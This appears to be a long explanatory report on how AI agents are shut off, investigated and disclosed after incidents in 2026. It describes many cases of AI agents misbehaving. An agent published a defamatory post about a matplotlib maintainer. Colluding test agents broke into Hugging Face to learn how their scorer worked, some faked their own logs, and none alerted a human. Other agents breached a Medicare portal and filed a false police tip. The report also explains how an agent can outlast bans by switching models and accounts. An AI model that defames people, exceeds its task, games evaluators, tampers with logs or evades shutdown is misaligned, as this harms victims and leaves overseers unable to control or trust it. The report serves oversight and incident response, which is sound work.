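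On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, showing its users a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. The next day, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) observes that both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law. On 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final decision on whether Amazon can keep Perplexity's agent out.

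The August ruling may protect agents that run in the cloud less. When one of OpenAI's dots visits a shop, a cloud computer running the agent contacts the shop's servers, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that only the user had access. If courts accept that distinction, local agents would have the most protection under the anti-hacking law, and they are also the hardest for a website to detect.

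### Whose permission should count?

Websites argue that they pay for agents' visits and get little in return. NZ Herald's *The big squeeze* describes a sports website that received 13 million visits from AI crawlers in a month but only about 600 readers from them. Google's crawlers visited 15 million times and brought millions of readers. These figures are from 2025 and cover crawlers, not personal agents. An agent that checks one train time probably loads about as many pages as its owner would have, so the server costs are similar. Lost advertising is a better argument, because agents don't look at ads. It also gives websites a motive to block agents that they don't always mention. Amazon sold about $68 billion of advertising in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon-Perplexity Lawsuit Heralds Start of Shop-Bot Wars*.

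Website operators also can't see who is responsible for an agent. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them, but Amazon can't easily check this from outside.

Agent makers reply that a person may ask someone else to do anything she could lawfully do herself. Perplexity calls its assistant an extension of the user, and Meta says that rejecting a personal agent means rejecting the customer behind it. They have some official support from David Sacks, an investor whom CBS News describes as the White House's AI czar. He said that customers who share passwords with their agents may be breaking their bank's terms, but that doing so is in no way a cyberattack. He thinks banks should support agents that act on a user's instructions.

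Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's agreement before it takes orders. Meta would presumably prefer to compare it to a friend who has your shopping list. I think Muse is somewhere in between. Like a friend, it acts for one customer at a time, but it is run by a large company that does the same errand for thousands of others. Amazon's position is a little awkward because its own Buy for Me feature purchases products from other brands' websites.

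The case for letting an agent act for a user seems strongest when an account holds the user's own money or records, because the user can't get those elsewhere. It is weaker for a free article funded by advertisements, since the publisher never agreed to supply it without them. But banks also have the most reason to be careful, because a mistaken transfer is much worse than a mistaken grocery order. Making customers liable for an agent's mistakes weakens the banks' objection about cost, though banks would still have to handle complaints from customers who lost their savings.

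### Read-only access

Read-only access lets an agent view information but not take actions. A bank can offer a connection that lets the agent request a balance or a list of payments but has no command for moving money. Citi already allows this through approved companies that retrieve financial data with the customer's consent. Schwab is building its own connection using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI programs to outside tools. The protocol doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to set those limits itself. Similarly, the fashion company Tapestry lets agents browse its brands' websites but not buy, mainly because it fears fraudulent purchases.

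Sacks calls read-only access a sensible interim step, and I agree. A customer who wants advice on her spending no longer has to hand over a password that also allows transfers. But read-only access doesn't help someone who wants her agent to pay the gas bill, so she may still share her password. It also doesn't prevent leaks. Ash, the agent that sent a stranger 124 email records, could have done the same with bank statements it was only allowed to read.

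A bank could go further and let an agent prepare a payment for the customer to confirm. This would fit the view of Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, that a person should stay involved when money leaves an account. The bank would have to send the confirmation request to a device the agent can't control; otherwise the agent could approve its own payment.

### What each party can shut off

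A platform's ban affects only that platform. Other parties can stop more of the agent, but each of them may leave something running.

| Action | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Platform suspends the account | Posts and messages from that account | The agent, its schedule and its other accounts |
| Model provider cancels the key | Every step that needs that provider's models | Jobs that use no model, and the whole agent if it has another model |
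| Hosting company shuts down the machine | The scaffold, the schedule and every program on the machine | Copies of the agent elsewhere, and access tokens that still work |
| Operator stops the agent and revokes its access | Everything she knows about | Copies and accounts she has forgotten |

Suppose the researcher's agent keeps emailing journals with its false accusation. The mail provider suspends its account, but the scaffold keeps running the model every half hour. If the agent has a standing instruction to follow up with every editor, it may treat the suspension as a technical fault and use the contact forms on the journals' websites instead. Ash's false warning likewise went out by email even though Moltbook had suspended Ash's account.

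If the model provider then cancels the researcher's key, OpenClaw switches to the next model in its list, and any script that sends a stored message keeps working without a model.

The hosting company can stop all of this at once by switching off the machine. This is usually the best option for an outsider, because a platform can often find the hosting company from the agent's network address. It works less well if the agent runs on a home computer, since the address then leads to an internet provider, which may be reluctant to disconnect a household over rude emails. Even after the machine is switched off, anyone with a backup of the agent's files can restart it elsewhere.

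The researcher can do the most to stop the agent, but closing the chat window isn't enough. Stopping the gateway may leave background programs running, such as the two endless scripts that Ash started. Changing a password doesn't always cancel tokens that a service has already issued, so she should revoke those separately. She also has to notice the problem and decide to act. The MJ Rathbun agent kept running for six days after it published its attack.

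Commercial agents are easier to stop because one company often controls several of these parts. *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes* describes how each of OpenAI's dots has its own cloud computer and keeps working after its user closes the chat. Shutting the user's laptop therefore doesn't stop the agent, but OpenAI can shut it down completely.

### Why an agent can outlast a ban

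An agent stops when it loses something it needs and can't replace. Models are easy to replace. If each of three model providers had an independent 50% chance of cutting an agent off in a given month, the chance that all three did so would be 12.5%. If the operator also keeps a model on her own computer, no model provider can stop the agent by cutting off access.

Accounts can be nearly as easy to replace. Suppose a platform takes an average time D to ban each account and the agent takes a time c to open the next one. The agent is then active for a share of the time equal to

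D / (D + c)

If the platform takes five days to notice the agent and a new account takes an hour to open, the agent is active more than 99% of the time. Catching it in one day lowers this only to 96%. If the platform still takes five days but makes every new account wait five days before posting, the agent is active 50% of the time. Delaying new accounts therefore works better here than faster detection, though it also makes every new human user wait. An agent can get around the delay by opening spare accounts in advance, unless the platform limits how many one person can have.

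This can happen with any agent that has a goal, a browser and an instruction to work around errors, even if the agent has no wish to survive. An operator might write that instruction just so that overnight jobs get finished.

Platforms could share bans so that an operator banned on one site couldn't move her agent to the next. This would require an identifier that follows her between sites, which creates privacy problems. Sharing bans would also spread mistakes. In the earlier example, the 49,500 people whom one platform wrongly suspended could be locked out of all the others too.

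## Reconstructing what happened in an incident

Stopping an agent doesn't explain why it did harm. If the researcher shuts down the agent that accused a journal author of inventing data, she still doesn't know whether the cause was the model, a line in her SOUL.md, a misleading web page or an instruction she has forgotten giving. Each cause has a different remedy, and if she picks the wrong one, her next agent may do the same thing.

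### Three kinds of cause

Air accident investigators rarely stop at "pilot error". One common scheme in aviation also covers the conditions on the day, the supervision of the crew and the habits of the airline. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a similar scheme for agents, with three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how people built the agent, and stay the same wherever it runs. They include the training data, the training method, the scaffold and the system prompt, which is the standing text that a developer places before every conversation.
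- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. They include an unclear task, a tool with too much access and a web page containing a prompt injection.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did. It may miss something (observation), misread its significance (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or carry out a good choice badly (action execution).

System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to harm. When an agent obeys a malicious web page, for example, the scaffold's failure to filter the page's text is a system factor, the page itself is a contextual factor, and the agent's mistaking the text for a legitimate instruction is the cognitive error. A developer can improve the filter, and an operator can block the page. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to sort visible mistakes, not to imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

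An investigator needs different evidence to test each kind of cause.

| Evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffold logs, documentation and change logs | System factors |
| User's instructions, pages and emails the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions and errors | Contextual factors |
| Chain of thought, outputs and actions, with timestamps | All three |

Ezell and colleagues show how little an outsider can learn about an incident without the logs. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe the flaw but don't establish whether Copilot mistook the commands hidden in the email for its user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two errors need different fixes, and only Microsoft had the logs.

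An investigator may also want to run the incident again. This requires the same model version, settings and inputs, and often the developer's help.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the agent's GitHub account was created on 31 January and the agent submitted the code on 10 February. The agent proposed replacing one function with a faster one in three files, and included tests showing a 36% speed-up.

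Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the AI agent's code change because the task was meant for human contributors. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the volunteers had been coping with a surge of AI-generated code. Shambaugh had written up the task to give beginners practice, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a person either.

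Willison recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh used the same title for a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, and the AI Incident Database reproduces some of them. He describes the attack as an 1,100-word rant. The agent had researched him, made up some of the facts and published the post under its own name. It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

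The attack was fairly persuasive. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link to its blog instead of his. Then the technology site Ars Technica attributed quotations to him that he had never said or written. Its reporter had used AI to produce them, and the site withdrew the article.

### What public timestamps could show

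For several days nobody knew who ran the agent, so Shambaugh asked his readers for help analysing its activity. One of them, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet with instructions for extracting the agent's history from GitHub. Anyone can see when a GitHub account posted a comment or proposed code, and a complete list of those times shows how long the account was active without a pause.

Shambaugh collected fuller data and found a continuous 59-hour block of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The agent published its attack eight hours in, probably early on Wednesday morning.

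This is good evidence that software ran the account, since a person would have had to sleep, but much weaker evidence that nobody told the software to attack Shambaugh. An operator can send an agent one sentence at any time without leaving a record on GitHub, so the 59 hours would look the same either way.

Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have suggested where its operator lived. This didn't work because the agent spent much of its time answering other people, so the plot seemed to show when American users were awake.

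### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. It had scheduled jobs for finding projects, fixing bugs and answering comments, and an instruction to blog frequently about its work.

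The operator's messages were short, mostly five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the agent mentioned that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it to act more professionally. In a statement, the operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it went out. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say", but it comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out "not".

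The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people often use to make a model misbehave, and someone could easily write something similar for fun.

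The statement didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. The apology was conditional. It read, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

Applying the framework of Ezell and colleagues to the case gives several possible causes, and most of the evidence for them is private.

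| Kind of cause | Possible cause in this case | Record that would test it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A model willing to attack a named person | The model version used for the post | Operator and model provider |
| System or contextual | The combative lines in SOUL.md | Every earlier version of the file | Operator, if anyone |
| Contextual | Orders to respond without asking, and a blog that nobody checked | The operator's messages to the agent | Operator, and in part the model providers |
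| Cognitive | Treating a rule about contributors as a personal insult | The chain of thought before the post | Operator or model provider |

SOUL.md doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two categories, because it works like a system prompt but both the operator and the agent can rewrite it. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise choosing whichever category helps find a fix. The three categories also have no obvious place for poor supervision, which the aviation scheme treats as a separate level. Poor supervision may be the most important cause in this case, because a person who read the post could have taken it down that morning, whatever led the agent to write it.

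### Three explanations and the missing log

Shambaugh put odds on three explanations after reading the operator's statement.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instructions | 75% | The 59-hour block, posts researched and written too fast for a person, an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous operator whom nobody can check, who could have messaged the agent at any time and waited six days to come forward |
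| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and a study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook |

He also compared writing styles. The agent's posts had the usual signs of AI text and straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if someone had written it in a word processor. This suggests different authors, but the styles would also differ if the operator had ordered the attack and left the writing to the agent. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which gave the operator a possible motive, but Shambaugh thinks it was more likely created by opportunists with no connection to the agent.

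Most of the evidence counts against a human impostor but does little to separate an agent acting alone from a directed attack. If better timing data ruled out an impostor completely, the probabilities would become 79% for an agent acting alone and 21% for a directed attack, because their ratio would stay at 75 to 20.

The record that could separate them is the activity log for the hours before the post, including the operator's messages. The operator hasn't published it, and a log from the operator's own machine would be open to doubt. Suppose an operator who was lying had a 50% chance of producing a convincing fake. A log with no order to attack would then raise the odds of the first explanation only to

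75 / (75 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5) = 86%

A model provider's copy would be far more convincing because the operator can't edit it. The operator switched between several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. But the request that produced the attack went to one of them, and the prompt probably contained SOUL.md and the latest messages. Outsiders don't know which company that was, but if it still had the record, it could probably have settled the question within an afternoon.

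Even that log might not show who made the agent so combative. Under Shambaugh's first explanation, the operator may have written SOUL.md much as it stands, or the agent may have rewritten it over time. Misspelled lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look human-written, while others look machine-written. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. Dated copies of the file would show when each line was added, and the log would show who did so.

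Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation hardly matters, because easy, untraceable defamation is dangerous whether or not a person orders it. That is fair from a victim's point of view, but the explanation matters a lot for preventing the next case, because a better default SOUL.md might stop an agent from drifting into an attack but won't stop an operator who wants one.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. The agent then went quiet.

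### Inside access to the Hugging Face case

Investigators had far better evidence about the OpenAI agents that in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, was contracted by METR.

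OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some agents with impossible tasks found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

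About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that somebody had exposed online. The next day, the same agent found a way into the company's servers, another gained deeper access, and many copied private data. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

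OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts (activity logs that include the chain of thought) and attested that it had removed nothing from them, but it could remove confidential information from the published report. It let the report quote at most thirty extracts of chain of thought word for word, so the investigators paraphrased the others. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

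### How the investigators checked for missing evidence

Wijk and colleagues had about 80 transcripts at first, then about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. To test how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from a copy of the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the transcripts included the agents that wrote only three of those fifteen.

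OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule, which selected any agent on the test that had interacted with the main message board. Including the earlier set, the investigators had now received about 1,300 transcripts.

They ran the test again with 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident for a sample of 100, since 99 successes are compatible with a true figure as low as 94.5%. The result is still a big improvement on 30%, and the extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some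 agents had successfully faked entries in their own logs.

The test worked because the investigators had two records of the same events. If they had only had the 285 transcripts, they could have read them all carefully without discovering that most of what happened was missing. GitHub's timestamps were similarly valuable in the MJ Rathbun case because the operator didn't control them.

Reading the transcripts was harder because many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, one person reading full time would need nearly a century to finish them. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages by hand.

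GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in its analysis that Wijk and colleagues took a while to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have detected any.

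### Motive and coordination

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They hoped private data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

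The investigators had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in the busiest hour for joining the attack, allowing more than one reason per agent. It labeled 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the model chose one main motive for each agent, about 60% were after the scorer and 30% after solutions or transcripts. Nobody had time to check these labels closely, and the two motives were often hard to separate. A better argument that the agents mainly wanted the scorer is that they could already calculate their flags, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them.

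The evidence of coordination is more solid because the messages survive. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing plans. Some gave up their chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent complied.

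The agents also coordinated badly at times. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The agents never found a general way to beat the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues can't tell how much the cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

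### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Their agreement excluded how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The report is therefore strongest on what the agents did and on contextual factors, such as the impossible tasks and the shared package store, and has little on system factors. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had received some training in working with other agents, which might explain a great deal, but the investigators couldn't pursue it. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained the experimental model.

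Other gaps were in the evidence itself. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, so they can't say what those agents would have done with the stolen data. Crashes and restarts had also erased short stretches of many transcripts.

The faked log entries, which appeared in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), are more troubling. An agent could make its log show one command while its machine ran another. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to be targeting the automatic scorer, not people. More skilful fakes would have been harder to find. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed any, because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts as well, but they can't rule it out.

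OpenAI had a say in the report's contents as well as its scope. The investigators admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. Even so, the company under investigation supplied the evidence, set the dates and could edit the report. In the MJ Rathbun case, Shambaugh could publish whatever he liked but had almost no evidence from inside the agent.

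### Can an agent's reasons explain what it did?

The account of the agents' motives in the Hugging Face case depends heavily on their chains of thought. These may not match what produced the agents' actions, as Ezell and colleagues also warn. An agent might write that it joined a large group project to get information about the scorer, when training had made it likely to join any such project. Reading more transcripts wouldn't settle this, because they would all contain the same kind of explanation.

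There are some reasons to take the text seriously here. The agents wrote openly about cheating and tampering, so they weren't producing only flattering explanations, and at least one assumed that the scorer might not see its thoughts. Their actions also mostly matched what they wrote. For example, the agent that handed out so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the ExploitGym programs, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

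The best way to test whether fear of the scorer drove the attack would be to run the same agents again and tell half of them that nobody would read their transcripts. If the explanation is right, that half should submit the flags they calculated and not attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this with the experimental model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, as a sensible precaution.

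An agent's later explanation of what it did is even less reliable. MJ Rathbun later commented that its operator had told it to stop wasting tokens on arguments, but only after the attack. According to The Shamblog, it claimed in the same comment to have deployed itself and given itself this guidance. A model asked to explain past actions has only its memory files and the current conversation to draw on, so it may produce a plausible story about events it has no record of.

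The published SOUL.md allows a rough version of the experiment. A researcher could give agents the file, refuse their code and see how many write an attack, then repeat the test without "Don't stand down". The result would depend on the model, which only the operator and the provider can identify. The test would also need many runs. If the file led to an attack once in every 50 refusals, a researcher who ran it 20 times would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing no attack.

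## Reporting incidents and telling those affected

Wijk and colleagues could study the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them its transcripts. Most people harmed by an agent will never see such records, so they depend on whoever ran the agent to tell them what it did. An orderly response has five steps:

1. The operator learns of the event and stops the agent if it is still running.
2. A person reads the log to confirm what the agent did.
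3. The operator tells the affected party.
4. The operator reports to an authority if a law requires it.
5. The operator publishes an account, so that others can protect themselves.

The victim of an attack may report it before the developer knows that its own system was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own testing was behind the attack, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Third parties also sometimes notice an incident first. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

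A useful report contains several kinds of information, and the operator doesn't learn them all at once.

| Information | Who can use it, and for what | When the operator could know it |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent visited and from which addresses | The affected party, to find the visits in its own logs | First day |
| What the agent read, changed or left behind | The affected party, to repair damage and warn others | Within days |
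| How the agent got in | The affected party, to close the gap | Within days |
| Exact model, instructions and tools | Other operators, to check whether they run the same set-up | First day |
| Why the agent did it | Developers, to prevent a repeat | Weeks later, or never |

Those affected can do most of the work of responding to an incident without knowing why the agent misbehaved, so an operator that waits for a full explanation before telling anyone withholds facts they could already use.

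### The Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government later presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
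| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it |

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

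The email arrived 83 days after the breach. The usual figure is 84 days because it counts from the US date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach, which it found in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". For at least 29 days, it knew and didn't tell the Australian government.

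Those 29 days are much harder to excuse. The agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. Anyone else who found the weakness could have used it while OpenAI's staff had a description of it on file.

The email was fairly informative. It explained how the agent got in and said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials, and offered a briefing. But it sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The email also called the matter a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but didn't convey that OpenAI's agent had already exploited it. The agency's head of information security initially told colleagues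 about a "potential vulnerability", and the news took another week or so to reach the prime minister's office.

Australia's own procedures therefore added nine days. A better address would probably have saved most of them.

### The hearing in Sydney

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, less than two weeks after the prime minister made the breaches public. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he explained the email by saying staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This explains why they chose that inbox, but not why four weeks passed before anyone used it.

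Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify the affected party before it fully understood an event, and work through the details with them. As evidence that this was possible, he said that OpenAI had started monitoring its models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is a great improvement on 83 days, but one case from the week before a hearing doesn't prove much.

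The earlier detection probably mattered as much as the new attitude, because a company can't tell anyone about a breach it hasn't discovered.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. This position partly served OpenAI's interests, since the company was already under pressure to disclose and a legal duty would bind its competitors too. But Kwon reasonably argued that OpenAI had been inventing its own standard and that a law would clarify what governments expect.

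### Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. But by then Anthropic had known for eight days about a case in Philadelphia. It told the police there the day after Orr's testimony, and published a report on that case and several others on 9 October.

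The Philadelphia agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On the night of 18 July it reached a police website that collects information about unsolved murders and filled in the site's form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the agent claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The agent left the name and contact fields blank.

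Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. A person would probably understand that inventing a witness in a murder case is destructive, but a rule against submitting any form would have been easier to enforce and would have stopped the tip.

The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic said the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair for this one. But the outcome depended on the police's spam filtering, which Anthropic couldn't have known until it asked. If the tip had gone through, investigators could have spent 81 days treating it as genuine.

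| Case | Days before the company found it | Days before it told the affected party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 83 |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 72 | 9 | 81 |

The police called the whole delay unacceptable. Most of it came from slow detection, and the remedy for that is better monitoring. But nine days was also too long to take to make a phone call, especially since Anthropic had written in September about criteria for what it reports and when.

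According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the report also describes Claude exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms it should not have, and getting around restrictions to reach certain public data. The forms included 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. The Insider reports that all 20 were incomplete and that the department didn't consider them.

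Anthropic stopped the automated process behind the tip and restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. It told each agency involved but didn't name the outside organisations in its report, because some had asked not to be named. The Philadelphia police identified themselves. Anonymity may make an organisation more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the company's account against the victim's.

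### How many cases remain undisclosed

ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be reviewing tens of thousands of breaches. It gives no source for the figure, and the confirmed numbers are far smaller. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His own tally from company reports and other documented cases is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

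The larger figure may have come from somebody confusing alarms with breaches. Suppose a company searches 300 million transcripts with a model that wrongly flags one in 10,000. The search will produce 30,000 false alarms even if no agent did anything wrong. If each alarm takes ten minutes to read, 20 reviewers working full time would need about six weeks to read them all. The company could truthfully say that it had tens of thousands of cases to investigate.

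The true number may still not be small. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, so more old cases will probably emerge. These reviews cover the companies' own training and testing, for which they have complete transcripts. Nobody is searching the agents that individuals run at home in the same way.

### Manifold's ledger

Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, has compiled a ledger of 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) gives the main results as of 30 October. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) had a fully disclosed root cause, and 12% (about seven) had the exact model and version disclosed.

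The ledger includes only publicly reported incidents involving a harmful action that the operator did not intend. It therefore excludes every case that a company has kept secret. Whether the MJ Rathbun attack qualifies depends on whether the operator ordered it.

The median is hard to interpret for two further reasons. An incident from September 2026 could be in the ledger only if somebody disclosed it within about two months, so recent incidents with slower disclosures are missing and the true median may be longer. However, the Hugging Face attack also prompted companies to search their old records, which produces a batch of cases with long delays and raises the median. If companies now detect incidents as they happen, future delays should be shorter.

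The 70-day figure measures the time to public disclosure, which may come well after the affected party learns of an event. The Australian government had OpenAI's email about two weeks before the public heard about the Medicare incident. On this measure, a company that told every victim the same day and published ten weeks later would do no better than one that told victims only when it published.

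The figures on missing details are more convincing because they don't depend on timing. Manifold also found that 92% of core details about the agents' set-ups, such as the system prompt and reasoning settings, were "not entirely revealed", which includes details that companies revealed in part. Nearly nine reports in ten didn't name the model. Companies leave it out by choice, or at least by habit, since they always know which model they were running and could name it in one line.

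### Why public databases lack the important details

Several other organisations keep public lists of agent incidents. Most of them sell something to prevent such incidents, which gives them a commercial reason to prefer longer lists, though the lists may still be accurate.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* has the most careful rules for recording incidents. It separates real harm from demonstrations, in which a researcher only shows that an agent could cause harm. A new entry needs a source that the staff can retrieve and that contains a sentence confirming what happened. The staff set aside reports they can't verify and don't count them.

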